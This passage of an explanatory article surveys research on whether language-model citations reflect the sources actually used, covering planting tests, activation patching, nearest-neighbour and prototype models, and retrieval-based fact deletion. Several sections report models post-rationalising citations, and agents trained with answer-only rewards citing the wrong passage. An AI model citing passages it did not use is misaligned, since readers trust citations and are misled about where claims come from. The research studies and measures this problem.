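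The figures for a given company's product also depend heavily on the test. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to public systems in August 2025. The cited page supported the statement for 79% of citations from GPT-5's deep-research mode, 58% from Perplexity's, and 31% from GPT-5 with ordinary web search. An earlier test, *DeepResearch Bench* (Du and colleagues, 2025), ranked the two companies the other way, with Perplexity's research agent citing more accurately than OpenAI's. OpenAI released a new model between the two tests, but the questions and judges also differed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench ranged from 78% for OpenAI's agent to 94% for Claude with search. To know how reliable its own system's citations are, an office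 would have to test them on its own manual.

#### Where research agents lose their sources

In many research agents, one component searches, another takes notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compared each component's sentences with the text that component had received. This let them separate invented statements from true ones that had lost their citations. At the benefits office, the notes might cite section 4 for the 30-day limit and section 9 for waivers. If the orchestrator combined both rules in one sentence and cited only section 4, the sentence would be correct but would lack a citation for the waiver rule.

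In Nvidia's AI-Q system, excerpts from a single document contained errors in 3.8% of sampled cases, while summaries of several documents had errors in 62% of sampled sentences. Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its input did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes. A claim with a bad citation may therefore have had a good source earlier in the process. An auditor could recover that source if the system had saved its intermediate notes. The automatic labels matched human annotators' labels in 76% of 50 test sentences, so the exact shares are uncertain.

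### Planting words in another passage

Even a perfect score in these tests would show only that the cited pages support the claims. To test whether citations also identify the passage the model used, Wallat and colleagues added irrelevant material to the prompt. They reasoned that the added material should not change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same.

They tested Command-R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to write answers with citations. It first predicts which documents are relevant, then which ones it should cite, then writes an answer without citations and finally one with them. Even before any planting, 522 of about 1,430 answers cited fewer documents than the model had selected for citation.

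For the planting test, the researchers took a short phrase from an answer, typically about four tokens, and appended it to a passage the model had not cited for that phrase. They then asked the question again. In one case, the model had answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited passages 1 and 2. When the researchers added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model gave the same answer but also cited the Nixon passage.

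When the researchers planted the phrase in a random passage, the model cited that passage 12% of the time. The rate was 57% for passages the model had treated as relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. The researchers counted only the cases where the original phrase appeared again in the new answer, which were 63–70% of the total. If the excluded cases count as failures to cite the planted passage, the 57% rate falls to 39%.

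Wallat and colleagues summarise this result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. But the 57% is the share of doctored passages that the model cited, in the variant where it did so most often, not an estimate of how many citations are unfaithful in ordinary use. In the *Rocky* example, the model also kept its two original citations, and adding a bad third one does not show that it had ignored the first two.

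#### One citation and four words

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with stricter rules. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so a model could cite the doctored passage only by dropping its original citation. They also scored every case, whether or not the planted words appeared in the new answer.

Khan and Bhuyan's main model was Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights. When they asked it who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*, it named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. Another of the five passages in the prompt was a plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode that mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. They appended four words from the model's own answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to that summary and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited the summary, although the article was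 still in the prompt.

Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the original test lacked. They ran each prompt without the planted words and subtracted the rate at which the model cited the passage anyway:

attributable rate = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | not planted)

In the main test, the second term is essentially zero, because removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the researchers had chosen a passage that the model did not cite for that sentence. The control matters more in a variant where they planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the model cited 100% of these passages before planting and 79–90% after, so the high rate after planting is not by itself evidence of post-rationalisation.

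The table shows the attributable rates on four datasets. "Related" passages came from the same search as the cited one, while "unrelated" passages came from a different question. The last column gives the range for three search agents that their developers made by further training the same Qwen model.

| Dataset | Qwen, related passage | Qwen, unrelated passage | Search agents, related passage |
|---|---|---|---|
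| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 10.8% | 12.8–14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 4.4% | 7.5–13.4% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 7.6% | 13.6–18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 2.1% | 3.6–5.9% |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia. RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan could not tell which difference lowered the rate. All four rates are far below 57%. The requirement to give only one citation probably accounts for much of the gap, since Command-R+ could cite a doctored passage without dropping a good one. The models and scoring rules also differed.

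The agents had learned to search by reinforcement learning, in which they tried many answers and received a reward that depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct. If such training also taught models to cite what they use, the agents should have followed the planted words less often than the original Qwen model. None did so by a statistically significant margin, and one, R-Search, was 3 points worse on RAGTruth. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of about 7 points, but could have missed a smaller one.

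This result makes sense, because an agent that found the right answer received the full reward even if it cited the wrong passage. But the agents could not search during the test, and had to answer from five fixed passages in a format they had not trained on. Their citations might be more faithful when they choose their own sources. Khan and Bhuyan propose penalising a model during training whenever its citation follows planted words. A model could learn to ignore planted words without learning to report which passage it used, so researchers would need a different test to check the result.

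### What a moved citation proves

Khan and Bhuyan treat a moved citation as a sign of post-rationalisation, but they acknowledge another interpretation. The model was prompted to answer using only the passages, so it could be following instructions when it cites one that contains the words of the answer, even if someone pasted them in. The cartoon summary, for example, already mentioned Batman and the Joker, so with "Heath Ledger plays the" added at the end it could pass for clumsily worded support.

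Apparent support explains some of the moved citations but probably not most of them. The unrelated passages offer no fitting context for the pasted words, yet the citation still moved at about half to three-quarters of the rate for related passages. Wallat and colleagues also tested whether their doctored passages could support the answers by giving the model only the doctored passage. It produced the original phrase in 14–21% of cases, compared with at least 30% when it had the passages it originally cited. Checking a sample by hand would have given a better estimate, but Khan and Bhuyan did not do this.

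A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the first citation may have been faithful even if the new one is clearly wrong. The model could have read Ledger's name in the article, cited the article for that reason, and then behaved differently when the prompt changed. The pasted words might even have contributed to the second answer, in which case the cartoon passage did influence it. The test shows that a few matching words can redirect a citation, which makes citations weak evidence of which passage the model used, but it cannot show that any particular original citation was unfaithful.

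The benefits office could learn more by combining planting with counterfactual substitution. It could paste "more than 30 days late" into the page on opening hours and change the limit on the deadlines page from 30 days to 60. If the model answered "60 days" and cited the page on opening hours, the citation would be false, because only the deadlines page contained that number.

Used separately, the two methods measure different things. Substitution shows whether an answer came from the retrieved text or the weights, but not which of several passages the model used. Planting leaves the facts alone and checks whether the citation stays where it was, regardless of whether the answer came from the text or from memory. If a model read the limit on the deadlines page but carelessly cited another page, only planting would detect the problem. If it recalled the limit from its weights but always cited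 the deadlines page, only substitution would. Abbas and colleagues tested the same Qwen model as Khan and Bhuyan, but the two groups' rates can't be added together or used to check each other.

### How one model decides to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss used activation patching to find out what triggers a citation inside the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. They asked the model simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", with two different prompts. The first prompt included a document that answered the question ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda"), and the second included a sentence of the same form about something else. Both prompts told the model to cite the document only if it had used it.

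The researchers examined the point just after the model had given its answer, when it could either start a citation with "[" or end the sentence with a full stop. They measured its preference as the difference D between the scores of these two tokens. The score for each patched component is the share of the difference between the runs that it restored:

score = (D<sub>patched</sub> − D<sub>irrelevant</sub>) / (D<sub>relevant</sub> − D<sub>irrelevant</sub>)

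Suppose D is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If patching a component into the second run raises D to 1, the score is 3/6, or 0.5, which means the component restores half of the preference for citing.

One of the strongest effects occurred at the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was identical in both runs, but the model's internal values at that word differed, apparently because an early layer had detected the same name in the document. Copying these values between runs was enough to restore or disrupt the preference for citing. Many components in the middle layers then contributed to the decision. Corrupting a single attention head removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring any one head typically recovered only 10–30%.

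Van Dort and Heuss expected the model's internal values at the answer, "Kampala", to determine whether it cited a document. If the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it, those values should contain information about that source. They found effects at that position, but these were not among the strongest. They conclude that the model may decide whether to cite by matching names, in a process that runs in parallel with the one that produces the answer.

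This would help explain the Heath Ledger case, where the planted words added the actor's name to a passage that already contained "Batman" and "Joker". But that case involved a different model, and the Llama experiment favoured name matching. Its irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so the name alone distinguished them from the relevant ones. A document such as "Uganda borders Kenya" would have been a better test, because it contains the name but not the answer. The researchers also did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not establish that the two processes were separate.

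Scaling the output of the important components did control how readily the model cited documents. When the model had failed to cite a relevant document, multiplying their output by 1.2 restored the citation in more than 90% of cases. Multiplying it by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. Across the full set of questions, however, strengthening the components also slightly increased citations to irrelevant documents.

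The same intervention helped very little when there were several documents. On 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, a set of citations counted as correct only if it included every necessary document and no others. The intervention raised the share of correct sets from 0.1% to 2.4%. Some failures were only formatting errors, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of a numbered marker. Still, the components seem to affect whether the model cites at all much more than which documents it cites.

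These results come from one fairly small model, and the detailed analysis used only one short document at a time. In a benefits manual, nearly every page mentions applications and many mention deadlines, so matching names alone could hardly identify the right page. A model that works well with such a manual must also use other information, and the experiment does not show what information.

### Whether readers check

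A citation protects readers from an unsupported claim only if someone opens it. Agnoli and colleagues cite 2025 research in which the Pew Research Center found that people who see an AI Overview are less likely to click on ordinary search results and rarely check the Overview against its sources.

The mere presence of citations can nevertheless make people trust an answer more. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed participants answers from a commercial chatbot with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. Participants reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random. At the benefits office, an applicant might more readily accept a refusal that cites section 4, even if section 4 is about opening hours.

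Participants who checked the citations reported less trust. The researchers controlled which citations people saw, but participants chose whether to check them. Checking may have revealed that a citation was useless, or people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check. The experiment is therefore better evidence that citations raise trust than that checking them lowers it.

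A reader who opened the source would have seen that it did not support the advice about the child's head injury, but could not tell from a correct citation whether the model had used the cited passage. Khan and Bhuyan consider post-rationalisation worse than an ordinary error for this reason. Wallat and colleagues call for user studies of how misleading citations affect trust and the use of information. Ding and colleagues' work with random citations answers only part of this question, because readers could have found that those citations were irrelevant by opening them.

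## Predictions computed from stored examples

With output interpolation, the software calculates one set of probabilities from stored examples and another from the network, then adds them in fixed proportions. It can therefore report exactly how much each example contributed to a word's probability. When passages are pasted into a prompt instead, their influence is hard to measure because the network mixes them with everything it learned in training.

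### The nearest-neighbour language model

Predicting from similar training examples is an old idea. In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) applied it to text classifiers by replacing the network's last step with a count of the labels of the 75 most similar training examples at each layer. Accuracy hardly changed.

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Through Memorization*, applied the idea to next-word prediction. They ran a trained language model once over a collection of text and, at every position, saved the vector the network had computed from the text so far, paired with the word that came next. A Wikipedia collection produced 103 million pairs, one for each word.

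To predict a word, the network computes a vector for the current text, and the software finds the k stored vectors closest to it (1,024 in their experiments). A neighbour at distance d gets the weight exp(−d), so close neighbours count far more than distant ones. The neighbours' probability for a word y is the weight of the neighbours that preceded y, divided by the weight of all the neighbours:

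p<sub>neighbours</sub>(y) = Σ<sub>i followed by y</sub> exp(−d<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>i</sub> exp(−d<sub>i</sub>)

The final probability combines this with the network's own prediction:

p(y) = λ · p<sub>neighbours</sub>(y) + (1 − λ) · p<sub>model</sub>(y)

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. Developers choose the value that gives the best predictions on a separate set of texts. In the main Wikipedia experiment, this value was 0.25.

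Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the software retrieves three neighbours:

| Stored example | Distance | Weight | Next word | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.368 | Canberra | 66.5% |
| B | 2 | 0.135 | Sydney | 24.5% |
| C | 3 | 0.050 | Canberra | 9.0% |

The neighbours give Canberra a probability of 0.755 and Sydney 0.245. The network alone gives Canberra 0.40 and Sydney 0.50, so without the store it would answer "Sydney". With λ at 0.25, the totals are:

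- Canberra: 0.25 × 0.755 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.489
- Sydney: 0.25 × 0.245 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.436

The stored examples change the model's answer. About 39% of Canberra's probability comes from two of them, A (34%) and C (5%), and the other 61% comes from the model's weights.

An auditor can also delete an example and recompute the prediction without running the network again. Deleting A leaves Canberra at 0.367 and Sydney at 0.558, so the answer depended on A, even though A supplied only a third of the winning probability. Deleting C would not have changed the answer. In a real store, the next-closest example would replace the deleted one, but the software could redo the sum just as easily.

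### Influence without support

Khandelwal and colleagues measured the store's effect in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Lower is better. On Wikipedia text, the store reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. A network trained on 100 million words did better with a store of 3 billion words (13.73) than a network trained on all 3 billion without a store (15.17). Adding a store of books to a network trained on Wikipedia reduced its perplexity on books from 34.84 to 20.47. A benefits office could likewise add its recent decisions to the store without retraining the network.

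Sometimes a single stored example supplies most of the probability. One test passage described a New Zealand rugby team that had made "a significant impact on the", and the next word was "development". The network gave that word a probability of 0.124. A stored sentence about the same team's captain received 99.8% of the neighbours' weight. With λ at 0.25, the final probability would be about 0.34, and nearly three quarters of it would come from that sentence.

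A stored example can help a model predict a word without supporting the claim that contains it. Another test passage described a singer's operatic debut in Pavia in 1909, and the model had to predict the word "Carmen" after "a role in Bizet's". The stored sentence with the most weight was about Mahler bringing Bizet's *Carmen* to a theatre. It helped the model predict the right word, but a reader checking the claim would find nothing in it about the singer.

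Khandelwal and colleagues chose these cases by hand from those in which the neighbours did much better than the network, so the cases don't show how often one sentence dominates a prediction. In a passage about a mushroom, the top neighbour had only 3% of the weight. An exact account of such a prediction can list a thousand small contributions, which few people would read.

### Where the distances come from

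The distances in the formula come from the network's own vectors, which are as opaque as those of any dense retriever. If the network had put B at distance 1 and A at distance 2, the answer would have been Sydney, by 0.541 to 0.384.

The distances also depend on details of training that barely affect the network's own predictions. Ton, Talbott and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Training of Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, added a penalty on large numbers in the vectors. On a small Wikipedia dataset, the networks trained with and without the penalty had similar perplexities on their own (76.4 and 76.0), but adding a store improved the first network more, to 70.6 compared with 74.1 for the second. On a larger dataset, a stronger penalty slightly improved the network itself, from 18.0 to 17.7, but made the combination with the store worse, from 16.1 to 17.5.

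The 39% in the Canberra example also depends on λ. If λ were below about 0.16, the answer would be Sydney. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a λ of 0.65 worked best when the store covered a different kind of text from the training data. Setting λ to 1 would make the whole probability traceable, but any word that followed none of the retrieved neighbours would have zero probability. Some correct words are always in this group, so the network has to supply part of the prediction.

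### Whether the examples themselves matter

The store improved predictions even when it contained only text that the network had already trained on. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) investigated why in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* They replaced the store with a second output layer, which held one trained vector for each word in the vocabulary. This layer read the internal values that the store had used as search keys, which come from slightly earlier in the network than the values the normal output layer reads. It recovered about 55% of the store's benefit.

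A second reading of the network's internal state, with no stored sentence involved, could thus provide more than half of the improvement. The accounting is still correct, because the software did add A's weight to Canberra's total. But a model without A, or without any store, might have improved its prediction in a similar way. The accounting therefore shows which examples the calculation used, though they may not have been necessary for the improvement.

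Xu and colleagues also found that a less accurate search gave better results. Perplexity was 19.17 with approximate neighbours and distances, and 19.74 with exact ones. Approximate search can miss some of the closest vectors and returns estimated distances, and the researchers suggest that these errors keep the model from relying too closely on text it has already seen. An auditor shouldn't describe the listed examples as the most similar ones in the store, because the search may have missed closer ones, and the examples' weights are based on estimated distances. The best λ also fell from 0.27 to 0.17 with exact search, so the share of a prediction that anyone can trace to examples depends on the search software too.

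### Rare words and combined facts

*Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) reports that a store improved overall perplexity but gave rare words a lower probability than the network alone did, because most of them were not among the retrieved neighbours. Khandelwal and colleagues had expected a store to help most with rare patterns, such as names and unusual facts. If the benefits office had an unusual limit of 37 days, the store might contribute nothing to the probability of "37". The whole probability would then come from the weights, and the accounting would show this.

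*Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (Liu and Kim, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Liu and Kim gave models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which received the higher probability. For sentences with relative clauses and rare words, adding a store raised the accuracy of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, from 41% to 70%. With common words, accuracy rose from 89% to 95%, so the gap between rare and common words narrowed but didn't close. Nishida and colleagues used the same model but measured the probability of the rare word itself, rather than whether the model handled the grammar around it.

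Liu and Kim also found that for sentences with rare words, neighbours with the same grammatical construction, even ones picked at random, helped more than similar neighbours without it. Searching by meaning alone mostly gave no benefit or made the results worse. An official who opened the examples behind a sentence about late applications might therefore find sentences that share its structure but are about something else.

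A store of examples also helps little with decisions that combine several facts. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) report in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* that nearest-neighbour models did well on memory-based tasks but failed at reasoning that combines several pieces of information, even with perfect retrieval. The late application requires such reasoning because the right decision depends on both the limit and the waiver.

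### RETRO and copied text

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, a language model that processes text in chunks. After each chunk, RETRO retrieves similar chunks from a database, along with the text that followed each one. A second network encodes them, and the main network uses the result in its middle layers to predict the next chunk. On some datasets, RETRO matched ordinary models that had ten times as many weights. A log can list every retrieved chunk but cannot show how much each one contributed, because the retrieved text's effect is not a separate sum that an auditor could read.

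Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, rebuilt a retrieval-enhanced transformer with 425 million weights and compared its predictions with retrieval on and off. Retrieval reduced the loss by 11% overall, 42% on computer code but only 3% on Wikipedia. They then sorted the tokens by how many consecutive tokens, ending with the current one, matched a retrieved chunk word for word. Almost all of the gain came from tokens that also appeared in a retrieved chunk. For the remaining tokens, retrieval made predictions very slightly worse on balance. When a token and the four before it matched, the average loss was 6% of the loss for tokens with no match.

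Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that copying test text from the database explained only a modest part of the benefit. They counted improvements on chunks with up to eight matching tokens in a row as evidence that the model did more than copy. Norlund and colleagues undermined that argument by showing that even much shorter matches help a great deal. But their database was about 2.5% the size of the original, so a full-sized RETRO might use retrieved text in more sophisticated ways.

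Copying is the easiest use of retrieved text to audit, because an ordinary text search can find the source. But a RETRO model may also ignore the text it retrieves, and the log would look the same. In *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025) trained versions of a 345-million-weight model with different limits on how much the retrieved chunks could overlap with the input. Versions with a limit below 32 of 64 tokens learned to make little use of retrieval, and performance improved sharply above that threshold. In testing, all the versions received ordinary, unfiltered chunks, so only an experiment could show which had learned to use them.

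### Imitating the store

Nearest-neighbour models never became common in deployed products, partly because the store for a 100-million-word collection can take up 300 to 500 gigabytes and the software has to search it for every token. Recent methods keep the performance benefit without the store.

In *Memory Decoder*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict the probabilities that the neighbours would have given. They combined its output with the main model's, using the same kind of weighted sum. Attached to the smallest GPT-2 model, the network reached a perplexity of 13.4, against 15.6 for a real store. It took 1.28 times as long as the base model, while the store took 2.17 times as long. *MLP Memory* (2025) describes another network that learns to imitate the retriever. In the Canberra example, such a network could still supply the 0.189 that decided the answer,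 but nobody could trace it to A and C, because the software no longer looks up examples when it answers.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a store only to explain answers. It builds the store from the words in the prompt, searches it for each word of a finished answer, and calculates how much each stored word helps the neighbours to reproduce that word. These scores are Shapley values, and they are exact because the neighbour formula is simple enough to avoid testing every combination. The method identified the relevant words 11–23% more accurately than its rivals on two benchmarks. However, the values are exact only for the neighbour formula. A different network wrote the answer, so they could still be wrong about why it wrote "30 days".

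### Prototype language models

*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, a newer design that returns to adding up contributions that someone can inspect, but replaces millions of stored examples with a few thousand learned patterns. Some of the researchers work at Guide Labs, the company behind Steerling-8B.

Most of PRISM is an ordinary transformer, which produces a vector z at each position. In a standard model, the output layer W turns z directly into a score for every word. PRISM first compares z with a bank of learned vectors called prototypes and keeps only the most similar, for example 32 out of 16,384. It gives each of these an activation a<sub>i</sub>, equal to its similarity to z, and all the others zero. The weighted sum of the active prototypes approximates z, and the remainder r is the difference. The word scores ℓ are then

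ℓ = W r + Σ<sub>i</sub> a<sub>i</sub> · (W p<sub>i</sub>)

Each prototype p<sub>i</sub> has a fixed list of scores, W p<sub>i</sub>, one for each word in the vocabulary. In a small model trained on children's stories, the researchers examined the unfinished sentence "Timmy learned that even if something breaks, it can be fixed with a little". One prototype mainly raised the score of "bit", as in "a little bit". Another raised the scores of practical words such as "help" and "work", and a third raised those of "love" and "care".

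Training rewards accurate predictions and a small remainder, and it also pulls each prototype towards the vectors of real training text. In the children's-story model, this pull hardly affected accuracy but raised the prototypes' average similarity to the nearest training text from 0.18 to 0.99. A prototype is still the centre of a cluster and not a stored example, so it can't be quoted as a source. Removing the remainder from this model raised the loss from 1.25 to 1.89, which nearly doubles the perplexity, though removing the prototypes did far more damage.

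Some prototypes are also too broad to explain a specific fact. One in the largest model raises the scores of years such as 1945, 1941 and 1944, and another raises those of "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio" after "San". If a similar prototype raised the scores of both "Canberra" and "Sydney", it would explain why the model named an Australian city but not why it chose that one. The preference for one city over the other would have to come from other prototypes or the remainder.

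#### Tracing a prototype to training data

The simplest way to connect a prediction with training data is to list the texts that most strongly activate the same prototypes. Like Steerling's list of similar documents, this list doesn't show which texts influenced the prediction.

Ley and colleagues also calculate influence scores, but they measure only a training text's effect on the prototypes, not on the other weights. Since each position in the training text activates few prototypes, the software can save a short record of it in advance. This made queries about 470 times faster than with EK-FAC, a common way to approximate influence functions over the whole network. The fast version kept roughly 80% of the top-ranked texts from the full prototype calculation, and its rankings overlapped substantially with EK-FAC's.

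These tests used five prompts and a model with 124 million weights. Agreement with EK-FAC is also limited evidence, because EK-FAC is itself an estimate and the researchers did not retrain the model without the texts they had identified. The scores do not account for how removing a text could change the transformer that decides which prototypes become active. The researchers list retraining tests and prototypes in earlier layers as future work.

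#### The cost in performance

The researchers trained PRISM and ordinary models of the same design on 10 billion tokens each. Accuracy is an average over seven benchmarks.

| Training text | Weights | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124 million | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.23% | 42.91% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350 million | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.20% | 44.88% |
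| FineWeb-Edu | 760 million | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.35% | 45.22% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6 billion | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.89% | 48.95% |
| Nemotron-CC | 1.6 billion | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.67% | 47.32% |

PRISM had higher perplexity than the ordinary model in every comparison. Its accuracy matched the ordinary model's only in the largest FineWeb-Edu run. That run also used more prototypes and activated fewer of them than the smaller runs, so the result doesn't show that the accuracy gap disappears as models grow. On Nemotron-CC, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to reach the accuracy that the ordinary model reached with 10 billion. In the largest model, the prototypes added only 1.7% to the number of weights and slowed training by less than 3%.

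#### Changing the prototypes

An auditor can test a prototype's effect by suppressing it. Ley and colleagues identified 86 prototypes related to sexual content and subtracted five times their normal contribution while the model generated text. Another language model rated the text's sexual content on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average rating fell from 0.67 to 0.15, with no loss of quality. This is good evidence that those prototypes affect the output.

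A list of active prototypes is weaker evidence about why two cases turned out differently. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) found in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* that image classifiers of this type can give the same explanation for different predictions, because the explanation names only the prototypes that contributed most. PRISM's complete sum would distinguish two such cases, but a short list might not. For example, an applicant with a waiver and one without could both activate prototypes for deadlines and refusals, but receive different decisions because of small contributions that the list left out.

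Suppressing a prototype leaves in place the influence that the related training data had on the transformer and the remainder. Ley and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe suppression as effectively removing the impact of that data. If the benefits office suppressed every prototype associated with an outdated handbook, the 30-day limit could still reach the answer through the transformer or the remainder.

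## Models trained to look facts up instead of memorising them

The benefits office could remove an outdated limit more easily if the transformer had never learned it. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) train models with this aim in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. A limited memory language model looks up specific facts in an external database while it writes, and its training discourages it from memorising them. In ordinary RAG and nearest-neighbour models, the network has usually learned many of the facts that are also in the external store.

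The group's earlier version, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), called the same design "large memory". It uses a sentence about Napoleon's birth to explain which knowledge should go where. The weights should hold the common knowledge that a person has a mother and is born at some place and time, and the database should hold the date and place of Napoleon's birth and his mother's name.

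### Taking facts out of the training text

The researchers started with about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, annotated a small sample by inserting a look-up call before each specific fact. A call names an entity and a relation, and the database returns a value:

Napoleon was born on [look up: Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

GPT-4o had access to the whole passage, so some of its calls relied on information that came later in the text. A model that writes from left to right could not have produced those calls. The researchers used a second model to find calls that were hard to predict from the preceding text, and discarded the hardest 10%. They then trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on the cleaned sample and used it to annotate the rest.

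The calls formed a database of 54.6 million triples, each with an entity, a relation and a value. Anyone can read an entry, but the triples use 8.5 million different relation names for 9.5 million entities. The same deadline could appear under "Filing limit" in one entry and "Time allowed" in another, so an official who corrected the first might miss the second.

During training, the model learns to predict the annotated text, but the returned values don't count:

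L = −Σ<sub>t</sub> m<sub>t</sub> · log p(x<sub>t</sub> | earlier tokens)

Here m<sub>t</sub> is 0 if token x<sub>t</sub> belongs to a returned value or is the marker that closes the call, and 1 otherwise. The model is trained to write "Napoleon, Birth Date" but not to predict the date inside the call. The date does count when it appears again after the call, but the model can then copy it. Memorising the date would therefore help little, though the formula doesn't rule it out.

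When the trained model writes a call, software outside the network compares the query with the database entries and inserts the value of the most similar one. If no entry reaches a similarity of 0.6, the software can return "unknown". At the benefits office, the log might show the query "late application, filing limit", the matching entry and the value "30 days", all in plain words.

### Accuracy with and without the database

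Zhao and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 124 million to 382 million weights. They also trained an ordinary model of each size on the same text without the lookup calls, and compared the two kinds on three tests. FactScore measures the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. T-REx measures how well a model fills in the missing fact in a sentence, and PopQA measures how well it answers questions about obscure subjects.

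| Model | Weights | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same training text | 382 million | 14.0% | 52.0% | 22.7% |
| Limited memory | 382 million | 31.9% | 58.1% | 50.8% |
| Limited memory, database off | 382 million | 12.8% | 38.5% | not reported |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 34.0% | 60.5% | 29.2% |
| GPT-2 with RAG | 355 million | 20.1% | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Limited memory | 355 million | 23.9% | 58.7% | 52.0% |

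At all four sizes, the limited memory model did better than the ordinary one on every test. On two tests, the largest came close to Llama 2, which has 18 times as many weights, and on PopQA it did much better. But the limited memory model took about 1.7 times as much computation to train as the ordinary one, and 2.2 times as long to generate each token.

RAG did much better than the limited memory model on T-REx, probably because the test sentences come word for word from Wikipedia, which the retriever searched. The limited memory model did better on the other two tests, but the RAG system used an off-the-shelf GPT-2 not trained to use retrieved passages.

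When the database was turned off, the model's FactScore fell to slightly below the ordinary model's level, which Zhao and colleagues take as support for their claim that the model retrieves facts rather than memorising them. But on T-REx the model still got 38.5% right, almost three quarters of the ordinary model's score. Some of these answers may have been easy to guess from the sentence, but the researchers acknowledge that some factual knowledge stays in the weights.

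A logged look-up also doesn't guarantee that the model used the result. In a biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, the 382-million-weight model looked up the manager under whom he became a regular player. The database returned "Japan national team", but the model wrote "Shinji Ono". It also looked up the year he joined his club, received the club's name, and wrote "2013". An auditor can spot both errors by comparing the returned value with the sentence, which is far easier than searching the weights for the source of a wrong name.

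### Editing and deleting facts

If the office extends its deadline, an official can change "30 days" to "60 days" in the database without retraining the model. Zhao and colleagues tested such edits with questions that require several facts, some of which they had changed. Their model answered 69.6% of the questions in line with the edits, compared with 61.8% for the best rival method. They describe their result as an upper bound because they used the benchmark's complete database instead of one extracted from text.

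They tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 question-answer pairs on 200 invented authors. The goal is to make a model forget 5% of this material so that a statistical test cannot distinguish the model from one that never saw that 5%. A p-value above 0.05 counts as success.

For this test, the researchers trained an existing Llama model with 1 billion weights to look facts up. They then deleted the relevant database entries, which gave a p-value of 0.31 without retraining or loss of other knowledge. NPO, a leading method that retrains the weights, reached 0.14 but lowered the model's score for knowledge it was supposed to keep from 0.60 to 0.45. The limited memory model scored 0.55 on this second measure, though parts of that score are not directly comparable between the two kinds of model.

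### One deletion in three states

A system that still answers correctly after a deletion may have taken the answer from its weights or from another database entry. A single p-value can't distinguish these. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, separate them by running the same model with its database in three states:

- **FULL:** the fact is in the database and look-ups are on.
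- **DEL-ON:** the fact is gone but look-ups are still on.
- **DEL-OFF:** the fact is gone and look-ups are off.

For a fact f with the correct answer o, they define two quantities:

- Parametric leakage: L(f) = 1 if the model answers o in DEL-OFF, and 0 otherwise.
- Retrieval-mediated correctness: R(f) = 1 if the model answers o in DEL-ON but not in DEL-OFF, and 0 otherwise.

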